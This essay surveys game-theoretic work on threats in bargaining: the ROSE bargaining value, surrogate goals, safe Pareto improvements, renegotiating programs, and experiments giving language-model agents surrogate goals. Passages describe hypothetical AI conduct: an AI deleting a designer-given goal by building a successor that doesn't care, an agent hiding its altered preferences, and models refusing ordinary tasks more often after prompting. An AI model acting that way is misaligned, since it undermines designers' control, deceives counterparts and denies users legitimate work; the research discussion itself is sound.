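Diffractor wanted small changes in preferences to have only small effects. This rules out a more obvious way to remove threats, which is to start from what Bob would do if he cared only about himself and then split the gain equally. If he doesn't press the button, this method gives him 65 and Alice 25. But Bob has no selfish reason to press it or to leave it alone. If pressing it gave him a cent's worth of pleasure, he would press it at the disagreement point, and Alice's share would fall from 25 to about −25. Under ROSE, the same cent of pleasure raises Bob's share from 40 to 40.01.

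This partly deals with threateners who make themselves want the punishment. If Bob came to enjoy pressing the button as much as he would enjoy receiving 30, ROSE would give him 70 and Alice 20. His gain would match his enjoyment of the harm, however much harm the button did. But the rule would give him the same amount even if he had deliberately made himself enjoy it.

### Five axioms and a short proof

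In this simple case, Diffractor proves that ROSE is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- **Guaranteed minimum.** Each player gets at least as much as they could secure on their own.
- **Efficiency.** The players don't settle for an outcome if another would make them both better off.
- **Redundancy.** Giving Bob an action that duplicates something he can already do changes nothing.
- **More actions for Bob.** Bob never loses by gaining an action and never gains by losing one.
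- **Threat resistance.** Giving the players free buttons that destroy any finite amount of value changes nothing.

The proof starts with a slightly different game and changes it step by step into the one Alice and Bob are playing.

1. Bob can plant the orchard or take a special action that gives Alice 50 and himself 40. Alice can be sure of at least 50 by refusing to pay him anything, and Bob can be sure of 40. The total can't exceed 90, so these must be their shares.
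2. Give Bob free buttons that destroy as much of Alice's value, or his own, as he likes, up to some large limit. By threat resistance, the shares stay the same.
3. Let Bob build the wall as well. He could already produce the same result by taking the special action and destroying 50 of Alice's value, so the wall is redundant and the shares stay the same.
4. Take away the special action and all the buttons, which leaves only the wall and the orchard. Bob has lost actions, so he can't get more than 40. He can still secure 40 by building the wall, so he gets exactly that. The orchard still makes a total of 90 possible, so Alice gets 50.

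The proof works for any list of actions Bob might have. His ROSE share is the most he can get for himself, so any action that is worse for Alice than her share is equivalent to the special action followed by some destruction.

The argument is convincing if one accepts threat resistance, the controversial axiom. Diffractor defends it with the usual case for refusing threats. If Alice reacted to a weapon Bob had no wish to use, she would give him a reason to bring one.

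### When both sides can act

ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". When both players have actions to choose from, the rule imagines tossing a coin to decide who moves first. Suppose Alice wins. She chooses a strategy, assumes that Bob will respond with whatever is best for himself, and pays him just enough to choose the response with the highest total. The most she can keep this way is

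S_A = the maximum, over her strategies, of (the highest total Bob's response can produce − the most his response can get for himself).

Bob then offers her exactly that amount, plus a cent, to join him in the best arrangement overall, and he keeps the rest. If Bob moves first, the roles are reversed and he can secure S_B. Averaging the two orders gives

Alice's share = (M + S_A − S_B)/2,

Bob's share = (M + S_B − S_A)/2.

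The hot-dog vendors show how the averaging works. If the $1 vendor moves first, it goes to the beach. The $2 vendor would make $100 by following it to the beach and only $80 by going to the airport, so the $1 vendor pays it $20 to choose the airport, keeping $80 for itself. The $2 vendor then offers the $1 vendor $80 to swap places and keeps the remaining $160. If the $2 vendor moves first, it takes the beach and pays the $1 vendor $10 to stay away. That leaves the $2 vendor with $190 and the $1 vendor with $50. Averaging the two cases gives the $1 vendor $65 and the $2 vendor $175.

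The $1 vendor gets $30 less under ROSE than under the CoCo value. ROSE removes the reward for threats, but it doesn't necessarily favour the weaker party.

Free buttons still have no effect. If Bob moves first and presses one that destroys H, both the highest total and the most Alice can get for herself fall by H, so S_B doesn't change. If Alice moves first, Bob can still produce the highest total by not pressing the button, and pressing it gets him nothing extra, so S_A doesn't change either.

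The coin toss replaces the race to commit first. Diffractor thinks that if each side kept trying to get ahead of the other's plan, both would end up threatening to do as much harm as they can unless the other gives in. The rule therefore allows no such plans, and the first mover assumes the other player will just pick the best response.

The second mover can see the probabilities in the first mover's strategy but not the outcome of a random choice. In games like matching pennies, a player who could see the other player's coin would win every time.

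Extending the rule to three or more players was harder. Diffractor first treated coalitions as single large players and tested the idea on a shared house containing a bomb, modeled as a player who gets 0 by exploding and −1 by not exploding. The bomb could guarantee itself 0, but the rule gave it almost −1, which was too little to stop it from exploding. In the final version, individual players take turns in a random order, and each gets at least what it could guarantee on its own. Free destruction buttons make no difference in that version either.

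### Threats that spoil only the good replies

The button does the same damage whatever Alice does. In many real threats, though, the threatener does harm only if the target refuses. Diffractor acknowledged that such threats can still benefit the threatener under ROSE, and therefore called the property threat resistance rather than threat immunity.

Suppose Alice owns a shop. If she runs it herself, she gets 100 and Bob gets nothing. If she lets Bob run it, she gets 20 and he gets 60. Without weapons, both rules give her 100. Now suppose Bob acquires a device that destroys H of her value if she keeps running the shop but does nothing if she lets Bob run it.

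If Alice moves first, she runs the shop and Bob gains nothing by using the device, so she still gets 100. If Bob moves first, he sets the device. As long as H is at least 80, Alice can do no better than to hand over the shop, which would give Bob 60. So she offers him 60 to leave the device off and let her keep the shop, which leaves her with 40. Averaging the two orders gives Alice 70 and Bob 30.

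| Bob's weapon | CoCo: Alice | CoCo: Bob | ROSE: Alice | ROSE: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Button, H = 1,000 | −400 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Button, H = 1,000,000 | −499,900 | 500,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Conditional device, H = 1,000 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Conditional device, H = 1,000,000 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

Under ROSE, Bob gets half of what the threat would win him if he moved first. Once H is large enough to make Alice hand over the shop, increasing it doesn't help him. A more powerful device could still support a bigger demand, because the harm must exceed what Alice would lose by giving in. But her loss now depends on how much she has to give rather than on how much harm Bob can do.

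If both sides develop devices like this, Diffractor expects roughly a coin toss between Alice getting everything she wants and Bob getting everything he wants. That is much better than the CoCo value when a player can do harm at no loss to itself, but it is still risky for someone who has a lot to lose.

Having a way to surrender can also make Alice worse off. In the example of the wall and the orchard, adding the earlier option that yields −25 for her and 115 for Bob, whatever he does, lowers her ROSE share from 50 to 12.5. Pressing the button now spoils every outcome except surrender, so it acts as a conditional threat. Under the CoCo value, having more options never makes a player worse off. ROSE gives up this property so that free buttons don't affect the result.

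### Telling threats from haggling

It isn't clear that a bargaining rule should resist conditional threats completely. One reader pointed out that homeowners who defend their gold also make one of a burglar's options worse. A burglar following a rule that ignored this would attack anyway. Bob could also gain from a conditional action by finding something he actually wants to do, and the same reader thought it reasonable for Alice to pay him not to do it.

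A second reader raised the opposite worry, that ROSE already ignores too much. Suppose a baker has baked a loaf and can give it to Alice or throw it away. He gets nothing from keeping the loaf, so under ROSE she should pay him a cent. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a living this way. One answer is for the baker to phone Alice before he starts. If the ingredients will cost him $1, she can promise to pay $1.01, provided the loaf is worth that much to her. But this only covers his costs, and it requires her to commit before he bakes.

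The baker's problem follows directly from threat resistance. If he throws away a loaf that Alice values at $4, she is $4 worse off than if he had given it to her, and he loses nothing. In the proof, the rule likewise treated the wall as equivalent to a better outcome followed by some destruction. The rule cannot distinguish the baker, who made the loaf and is entitled to withhold it, from Bob, who has no right to press the button.

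The result changes if the baker can haggle. Suppose he and Alice each name a price and trade only if the prices match. Whoever moves first can insist on the price that suits them best, and the average price across the two possible orders is $2. The baker now gets half the value of the loaf because he can refuse to sell at any other price, which is a conditional threat to withhold it. Anyone proposing a rule that gives conditional threats no weight would have to explain why this kind of haggling is different.

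### What remains unproved

When players can pay each other, every game has exactly one ROSE value. When they can't, Diffractor looks for an outcome that the rule would select if an imaginary currency converted one player's gains into the other's, but a bargaining problem can have several such outcomes. One suggestion is for the players to bargain again over which outcome to use. Each successful round would improve what they get if the next one fails. Diffractor expects the disagreement to shrink quickly but hasn't proved it. A reader objected that one obstinate player could still threaten everything to win the last small share.

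These solutions have the appealing property that making disagreement worse helps a threatener only up to a point. Diffractor gives the example of two people who have agreed on a deal and then learn that sharks will eat them if they fail to agree. They should keep the same deal, unless the ability to walk away had been limiting what one of them could demand. Both players also do at least as well as if a coin toss decided who got their favourite outcome, within the limit set by the other's ability to walk away.

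There is also no proof that such a solution always exists when there is no money. Diffractor has a general existence theorem for rules of this kind, but ROSE fails one of its conditions. That condition is that a player who can still help others must keep a positive share, even when the calculation gives no weight to that player's own interests. Under ROSE, the others give up as little as they can in return for that help, and the amount they give up shrinks to zero along with the weight. Diffractor hopes to repair the proof.

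More importantly, nobody has derived ROSE from more basic assumptions about how agents reason. The uniqueness proof above covers only the case where Alice can do nothing but pay. Diffractor later adapted the proof to the general two-player game, but thought the axioms it needed weren't obvious enough to be satisfying. The formula may therefore be one of several reasonable ways to ignore free buttons.

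In a later comment, Diffractor announced a successor that would also resist conditional threats, but it turned out to have the same weakness. Diffractor then said that a second candidate "provably evades the conditional-threat issue" but still needed a lot of work. No published version seems to have appeared by September 2025.

Economists have mostly worked on other extensions. *Cooperative strategic games*, by Kohlberg and Neyman, defines a value for any number of players that deliberately includes their ability to threaten one another. With two players, it matches Kalai and Kalai's solution. Ray and Vohra (2025) extend Nash bargaining to groups that can walk away together.

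### If Bob rejects the rule

Another reader asked how two ruthless players could reach a deal if each endorsed a different bargaining solution. This is especially hard when the button is free. Suppose Alice follows ROSE and offers Bob 40.01, while Bob insists on his CoCo share of 115. If she refuses, he can build the wall, press the button and still have 40, a cent less than she offered, while she loses 150. If she gives in, he gains about 75, so he expects to gain by holding out if he thinks the chance of her giving in is more than about 0.013%.

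Alice could give him more to lose by making a better offer. If she left him with 50, demanding 115 would be worth it to him only if he thought there was more than a 13% chance of her giving in. The better offer doesn't reward him for having the button, as long as she would have offered him 50 without it. She keeps 40 if he accepts, but if he presses the button anyway, she still suffers all the harm it can do.

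## Surrogate goals: redirecting the threat to something harmless

A target that can't prevent a threat may still influence what the threatener does after a refusal. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) suggests that an agent could give itself a new goal, one it would otherwise consider meaningless, in the hope that threateners will target that goal instead. Baumann imagines a woman who values her life above money and may meet an extortionist who threatens to kill her. She changes her preferences so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The extortionist then threatens to make the sphere instead of killing her, so she survives even if she refuses and he carries out the threat.

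Baumann called this a surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work a year earlier, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. People can't easily rewrite their own preferences, so Baumann thought the idea was more realistic for advanced AI systems, whose designers could include the surrogate goal from the start.

### Burning $100 instead of spending it

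Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give a more practical example. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. A competitor tells the agent to leave the local market, or she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business. A surrogate goal would work like this:

1. Bob looks for something that would cost the competitor as much as the advertisements but do him no harm. He chooses the burning of $100 of her own money.
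2. He makes his agent care as much about preventing this as about preventing the advertisements.
3. He gives the competitor a way to check that the agent really has this goal.
4. She threatens to burn the money, and the agent gives in exactly as often as it would have done before.
5. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she is $100 poorer and Bob has lost nothing.

In the extortion game, g, d, c and the chance of compliance stay the same. The agent still acts as if it faced the harm H, but the harm to Bob falls to zero. Extortion is as profitable as before. Baumann says explicitly that the target may still lose resources, and that the extortionist may become more powerful by collecting them.

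The scheme works only if burning the money costs the competitor about as much as the advertisements would. If it costs more, she will stick to advertisements, and if it costs much less, she has more reason to make threats. Baumann therefore wants the change to leave threats about as attractive as before. He worries that threateners might punish a change that hurt them, and would aim the punishment at what the target originally cared about.

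The competitor also has to believe that the agent minds burned money. If she thinks the new goal is a ruse, she will threaten to run the advertisements instead. An agent that has already changed its preferences has a reason to hide them, because telling people that it hates burned money encourages them to burn some. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. Threateners might also be able to check what an AI system cares about by running a faithful simulation of it.

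Finally, the agent shouldn't pursue the surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. Bob doesn't want an agent that spends his profits campaigning against people who burn banknotes. Baumann proposes either a goal of preventing something that almost never happens by itself, such as the creation of the platinum sphere, or a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat. The second kind of goal requires the agent to tell threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

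### Giving the threatener a reason to switch

If both threats cost the competitor $100 and work equally well, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. She might also threaten to do both. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* solves this by making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper to carry out. Bob's agent could treat a threat to burn $99 like a threat to spend $100 on hostile advertising. If it refuses half the time, the competitor saves an average of 50 cents by choosing the surrogate.

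Oesterheld and colleagues mention another remedy, making the agent give in less often to threats against the original goal. This could backfire if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, because the agent would then refuse more of the threats that can hurt Bob.

Bob may not know what the advertisements would cost her. Baumann names such private information as an obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) begins a model in which the threatener knows better than the target how much each threat would hurt the threatener, for instance by damaging its reputation. Suppose most competitors would have to pay $100 for the advertisements, but one owns a newspaper and could run them for $20. The newspaper owner won't burn $99 to save $20. So the threateners who keep using the original threat are those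 who can carry it out most cheaply.

A threat that affects several people causes a similar problem. Baumann imagines that the woman's relatives also want her to live, and that each adopts a different surrogate goal. A death threat would put pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a platinum sphere would work only on her. To prevent this, everyone's surrogate goals would have to overlap the way their original goals do. Baumann doesn't know how people would coordinate on that, and some might do better by choosing a surrogate other than the one assigned to them.

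### Improvements that don't depend on who would win

In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published a more general version of the idea, called a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, no matter how the original would have been played.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, explain why this is useful. Suppose someone can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Which is better for them depends on who would swerve, and game theorists have no agreed way to predict that. But suppose the alternative is a second game of Chicken where every payoff is double the old one, plus 4. The incentives are the same, so Alice and Bob will probably make the same choices in both games. If every result in the new game is better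 for both of them than the matching one in the old game, they should play the new game, and nobody has to predict who would swerve.

The argument depends on two assumptions: players never choose an option that is worse than another option whatever the other players do, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and then adding a constant turns one game into the other.

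Surrogate goals work the same way. Bob's agent responds to a threat to burn money as it would have responded to a threat to run advertisements, so the competitor is just as likely to succeed. Whatever would have happened without the surrogate goal, the competitor does about as well and Bob does at least as well.

### A milder game of Chicken

It can be hard to prove that an agent has a surrogate goal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that others would need to see in detail how the agent makes decisions, which seems impossible when the decisions happen in people's heads. They study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. In one such scheme, which they call a token game, the players write their choices on pieces of paper and reveal them together. The choices mean nothing in themselves, but the players have promised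 in advance what they will do for each combination.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the players pay each other. Its example is a game of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so neither driver expects a concession. But the drivers can use this option to carry out their promises in the token game.

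| What the drivers choose | Chicken | Token game | What they have promised to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery, with a 5 in 12 chance that they crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

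Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the two games have the same structure. A driver who would have dared in the original game should write "dare" in the token game. Neither driver does worse in any row, and each now loses 2 instead of 9 if they crash. The drivers don't have to agree on who would have swerved.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also work out when such improvements exist. If players can pay each other, an improvement exists whenever none of the outcomes they might plausibly reach has the highest possible total payoff. If some do, an improvement exists only if one player gets the same payoff in all of those top outcomes. That payoff must also be the player's best or worst plausible payoff, and the player must have at least one other plausible payoff.

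Players can also make an improvement possible by promising to destroy some of their own payoff. In a two-player game, this works if both players could do better than in each plausible outcome, and in some cases where a single outcome can't be improved. But if no ordinary token game would help, adding these promises can't make both players better off.

Bringing in an outsider almost always works. Suppose the second driver can't concede, so every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6 and payments between the drivers don't help. The drivers sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if they both write "dare". They promise that if this happens, they will swerve instead of crashing and each pay the outsider 12, which leaves each with the usual −9. If each dares one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and they can split the price. This kind of improvement is impossible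 only if every plausible outcome has the same total payoff and no other outcome has a higher total.

In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 options, token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods. The players would still have to agree on which improvement to use. Changing the agents' goals, as Oesterheld and Conitzer originally proposed, tended to leave disagreements that were easier to resolve than those left by token games.

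Token games do much less against extreme threats than the change from −9 to −2 suggests. The same formula must apply to every payoff, and the total of 8 limits how far the drivers can raise the better ones. No token game with payments can multiply a driver's payoffs by less than one half. If the crash were worth −1,000,000 instead of −9, the token version would still be worth about −500,000.

Payments help even less in the extortion game. If the threatener demands money, the two sides' payoffs add up to zero whether the target is left alone or pays, but each side's own payoff differs between those outcomes. By Sauerberg and Oesterheld's rule, payments then can't produce an improvement. If the target loses 12 when the threatener gains 10, an improvement exists, but it can reduce the harm from a refusal by at most a sixth. The outside contract would replace the harm with a debt of equal size,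 which is little use if the harm exceeds everything the target owns.

A surrogate goal doesn't have this limit because the agent cares about the loss so that its owner doesn't have to. The agent can regard a burned banknote as a loss of a million while the owner loses nothing. The weakness is that the threatener has to trust that the agent really has the surrogate goal, which is the problem that led Sauerberg and Oesterheld to token games.

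### Programs that renegotiate

A safe Pareto improvement doesn't help if one side rejects it, perhaps because it fears looking weak. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) examine when each player would choose to use one. Their players submit computer programs that can read each other before acting.

In their example, two people's AI assistants have to agree on one of three slots for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and the second slot is the reverse. The third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth nothing. If each assistant is confident that the other will yield, each may insist on its own person's favourite slot, and they get no meeting.

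DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful, each proposes an outcome that is better for both. If they propose the same outcome, they carry it out, and otherwise they follow their original plans. Here both assistants could still insist on their favourite slots, but take the third slot when they clash.

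They prove that players would want to use programs like this if they believe others won't treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. They also show that each player can expect at least the lowest payoff it gets in any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each player. The fallback doesn't reward aggression, because it gives an aggressive opponent no more than that opponent would have got by giving in completely.

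In the extortion game, the outcomes that can't be improved are the ones where there is no threat or the target pays. The minimum is each side's lowest payoff in these outcomes, which is −d for the target and zero for the threatener. If the target refused, it would therefore lose no more than the demand, for instance by destroying 10 of its own money, and the threatener would lose nothing. The target's loss would stay at 10 even if the threatener could do a million or a trillion of harm.

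The threatener would then lose nothing if a threat failed, so any chance of payment would make threats worthwhile. When c is only 0.01, this gives up very little deterrence. The larger problem is meeting the conditions, which require the players to read each other's programs exactly, commit independently of each other and hold the right beliefs about those who opt out. In the research agenda, DiGiovanni says one of the algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

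### Teaching language models to mind burned money

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether real AI agents could have surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in another it threatens to burn an equivalent amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. A model with a perfect surrogate goal would respond to the threat to burn money exactly as it had responded to the ordinary threat, and would ignore the pointless one.

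The researchers tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. The third divided the task into three separate prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary threat it stood for, and finally responded to the rewritten version without being told about surrogate goals. The fourth was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

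Fine-tuning made models' responses to the two kinds of threat most similar, and the three-step method came close. The simple prompt did much worse and also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, which the other two methods barely affected.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, money was at risk of burning for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire, and the model could prevent it. The three-step method changed the chance that a model would do so by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 if it didn't, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much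 worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often.

GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-4 refused much more often when the simple prompt came before questions about its opinions.

The models were old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 two years earlier, and their other models included a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models might follow the simple prompt much better, but they might also be harder to test. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, so they already treated surrogate and ordinary threats alike. The researchers therefore changed the prompts to get more varied behaviour.

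The experiment tested only the target's side. The scenarios specified which threat had been made, so no threatener had to decide whether the surrogate goal was genuine or choose between burning money and spreading rumours.

### Whether the agent would keep its new goal

Yudkowsky came up with a similar idea independently and thought it would fail. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes an AI whose designers have given it a full description V of what people value. Because V also identifies what people would hate most, an extortionist could use it to choose a threat, and an error that reversed the AI's goals could make the AI pursue that outcome. The designers might therefore give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W treats a piece of paper with a particular number written on it as the worst thing that could happen. The extortionist would then threaten to write the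 number, and the faulty AI would fill the universe with harmless pieces of paper.

Yudkowsky objects that the AI would want to get rid of W. It would realise that nobody has any reason to write the number except that the AI hates it, so the best way to prevent the number from being written would be to build a successor that doesn't care. To avoid this, he suggests choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway, so that deleting the goal wouldn't prevent it, and giving it so little weight that the AI makes only a small effort to stop it.

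Baumann accepts that the agent might delete the surrogate goal or replace it with another, but doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. The agent could also care about keeping its altered goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to alter its goals at all, because it would take threats about platinum spheres seriously if that were the best policy for staying alive.

Yudkowsky prefers to keep early AI systems from representing what people consider worse than death. An extortionist could then learn nothing about it from the AI, though he could probably guess much of it anyway.

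### Whether the owner would become bolder

Vojta Kovařík, who examined these proposals in 2021, was more concerned about how the agent's owner, Bob, would respond. Once a refusal can no longer hurt Bob, he has a reason to make his agent refuse more often. The competitor may expect this and go back to threatening him with advertisements.

Kovařík illustrates the problem with bandits who rob merchants' caravans. The bandits agree to come unarmed, and the caravans agree to respond as if the bandits were armed. A caravan that gives in ends up with 3 if the bandits are armed and 4 if they aren't. A caravan that resists loses 2 against armed bandits but keeps 9 against unarmed ones. Resisting is therefore the better choice once more than half of the bandits come unarmed. The merchants needn't plan this, because those who happen to send tougher caravans will make more money and others will copy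 them. Bandits who foresee this and can commit in advance will keep their weapons.

A reader replied that the caravan should make a stronger promise, to resist exactly as often as it would have if all bandits were armed, and that bandits should come unarmed only for caravans that promise this. Kovařík agreed that such a promise would solve the problem but didn't see how anyone could make it. A world in which nobody had thought of unarmed robbery might be very different, and it is hard for a caravan to prove what it would have done there.

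Oesterheld replied that this difficulty was already known to those working on the idea and is often manageable. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal before making any other decision about bargaining, the altered agent makes all the later decisions, and it has no wish to be reckless. People could also send lawyers to negotiate and pay them according to the results of the milder game. The lawyers would lose money by incurring the mock penalties, even though they would know their clients didn't really mind them. But a client might respond by hiring a more aggressive lawyer.

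Researchers haven't settled how much an agent has to promise. DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards. An agent meets the weaker one if its demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part. It meets the stronger one if its demands are what they would have been had it known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% of a disputed resource from everyone meets the weaker standard, but it fails the stronger one if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a safe fallback.

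Extreme threats give the owner an unusually strong reason to be honest. Suppose Bob secretly tells his agent to refuse every demand for 10. He saves 10 each time the trick works, but he loses a million if the threatener discovers it and carries out the original threat. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below d/H, or 0.001%. This risk may restrain an owner who thinks carefully, but it is less effective against the gradual process Kovařík describes, because most owners who cheat would do well for a long time before one of them had the original threat carried out.

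Kovařík also asked why people don't already do this, if it works. They may do so without noticing, as when two people settle a quarrel by shouting instead of fighting. DiGiovanni's research agenda mentions single combat as a possible precedent. Kovařík added that some conflicts benefit everyone else. Companies could use the same methods to avoid competing on price, at their customers' expense.

### When both threats cost almost nothing

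If a threatener wrongly expects a target to give in, a surrogate goal could make carrying out the threat harmless. It could also protect other people, since a threatener persuaded to burn money instead of tormenting simulated victims would spare them. A ceiling on the target's utility can't do this. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying tougher measures such as a commitment to refuse, so that any punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate.

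But the agent's new preferences would have to be very strange. If a threatener can do a million dollars of harm for one cent, the surrogate threat must also cost it no more than a cent, so the agent has to regard burning a cent as a million-dollar loss. This is tolerable if the agent only minds the burning when it is part of a threat. But if it misreads an ordinary event as a threat, it may go to absurd lengths to save a cent. Even a side effect of 1 percentage point, about the best result in the language-model experiment, would matter a great deal in such an agent.

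The threatener also has very little reason to choose the harmless option when threats cost little to carry out. Suppose it gains 10 from a payment, the target gives in to the original threat half the time, and the surrogate costs a tenth less to carry out. If carrying out the original threat costs 5, the threatener will prefer the surrogate as long as it is no more than 1.7 percentage points less likely to work. If the original costs 0.01, that margin shrinks to 0.005 percentage points, and even a surrogate that cost nothing to carry out would raise it to only 0.05. A threatener with even slight doubt about the agent's new goal will therefore prefer the original threat, or make both threats at once.

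The target creates a much stronger incentive to threaten the surrogate goal if it gives in less often to the original threat. If it is 1 percentage point less likely to give in to the original threat, the threatener loses about 0.1 by choosing that threat, ten times what it would lose by carrying it out. But if a threatener makes the original threat anyway, the 1-point increase in the chance of refusal adds 10,000 to the target's expected loss when H is a million.

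The target also can't design the surrogate around a guess at what an average threatener would lose by carrying out the original threat. If some threateners would lose 5 and others only 0.01, the surrogate attracts them all only if they would lose less than 0.01 by carrying it out. For the threateners who would have lost 5, the break-even chance of compliance then falls from 33% to below 0.1%. The surrogate goal would protect the target from the most dangerous threateners, but it would also make extortion attractive to many more.

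Even if only a small share of threats aren't redirected to the surrogate, they can do great damage. If 99% of threateners switch and the target refuses half the time, the expected harm per threat is still 0.5% of H. That is 5,000 when H is a million and 5 million when H is a billion. The threatener needs the same effort and resources in both cases, so the larger harm gives it no additional reason to switch. And someone who wants to do the harm for its own sake won't accept a substitute, whatever the incentive.
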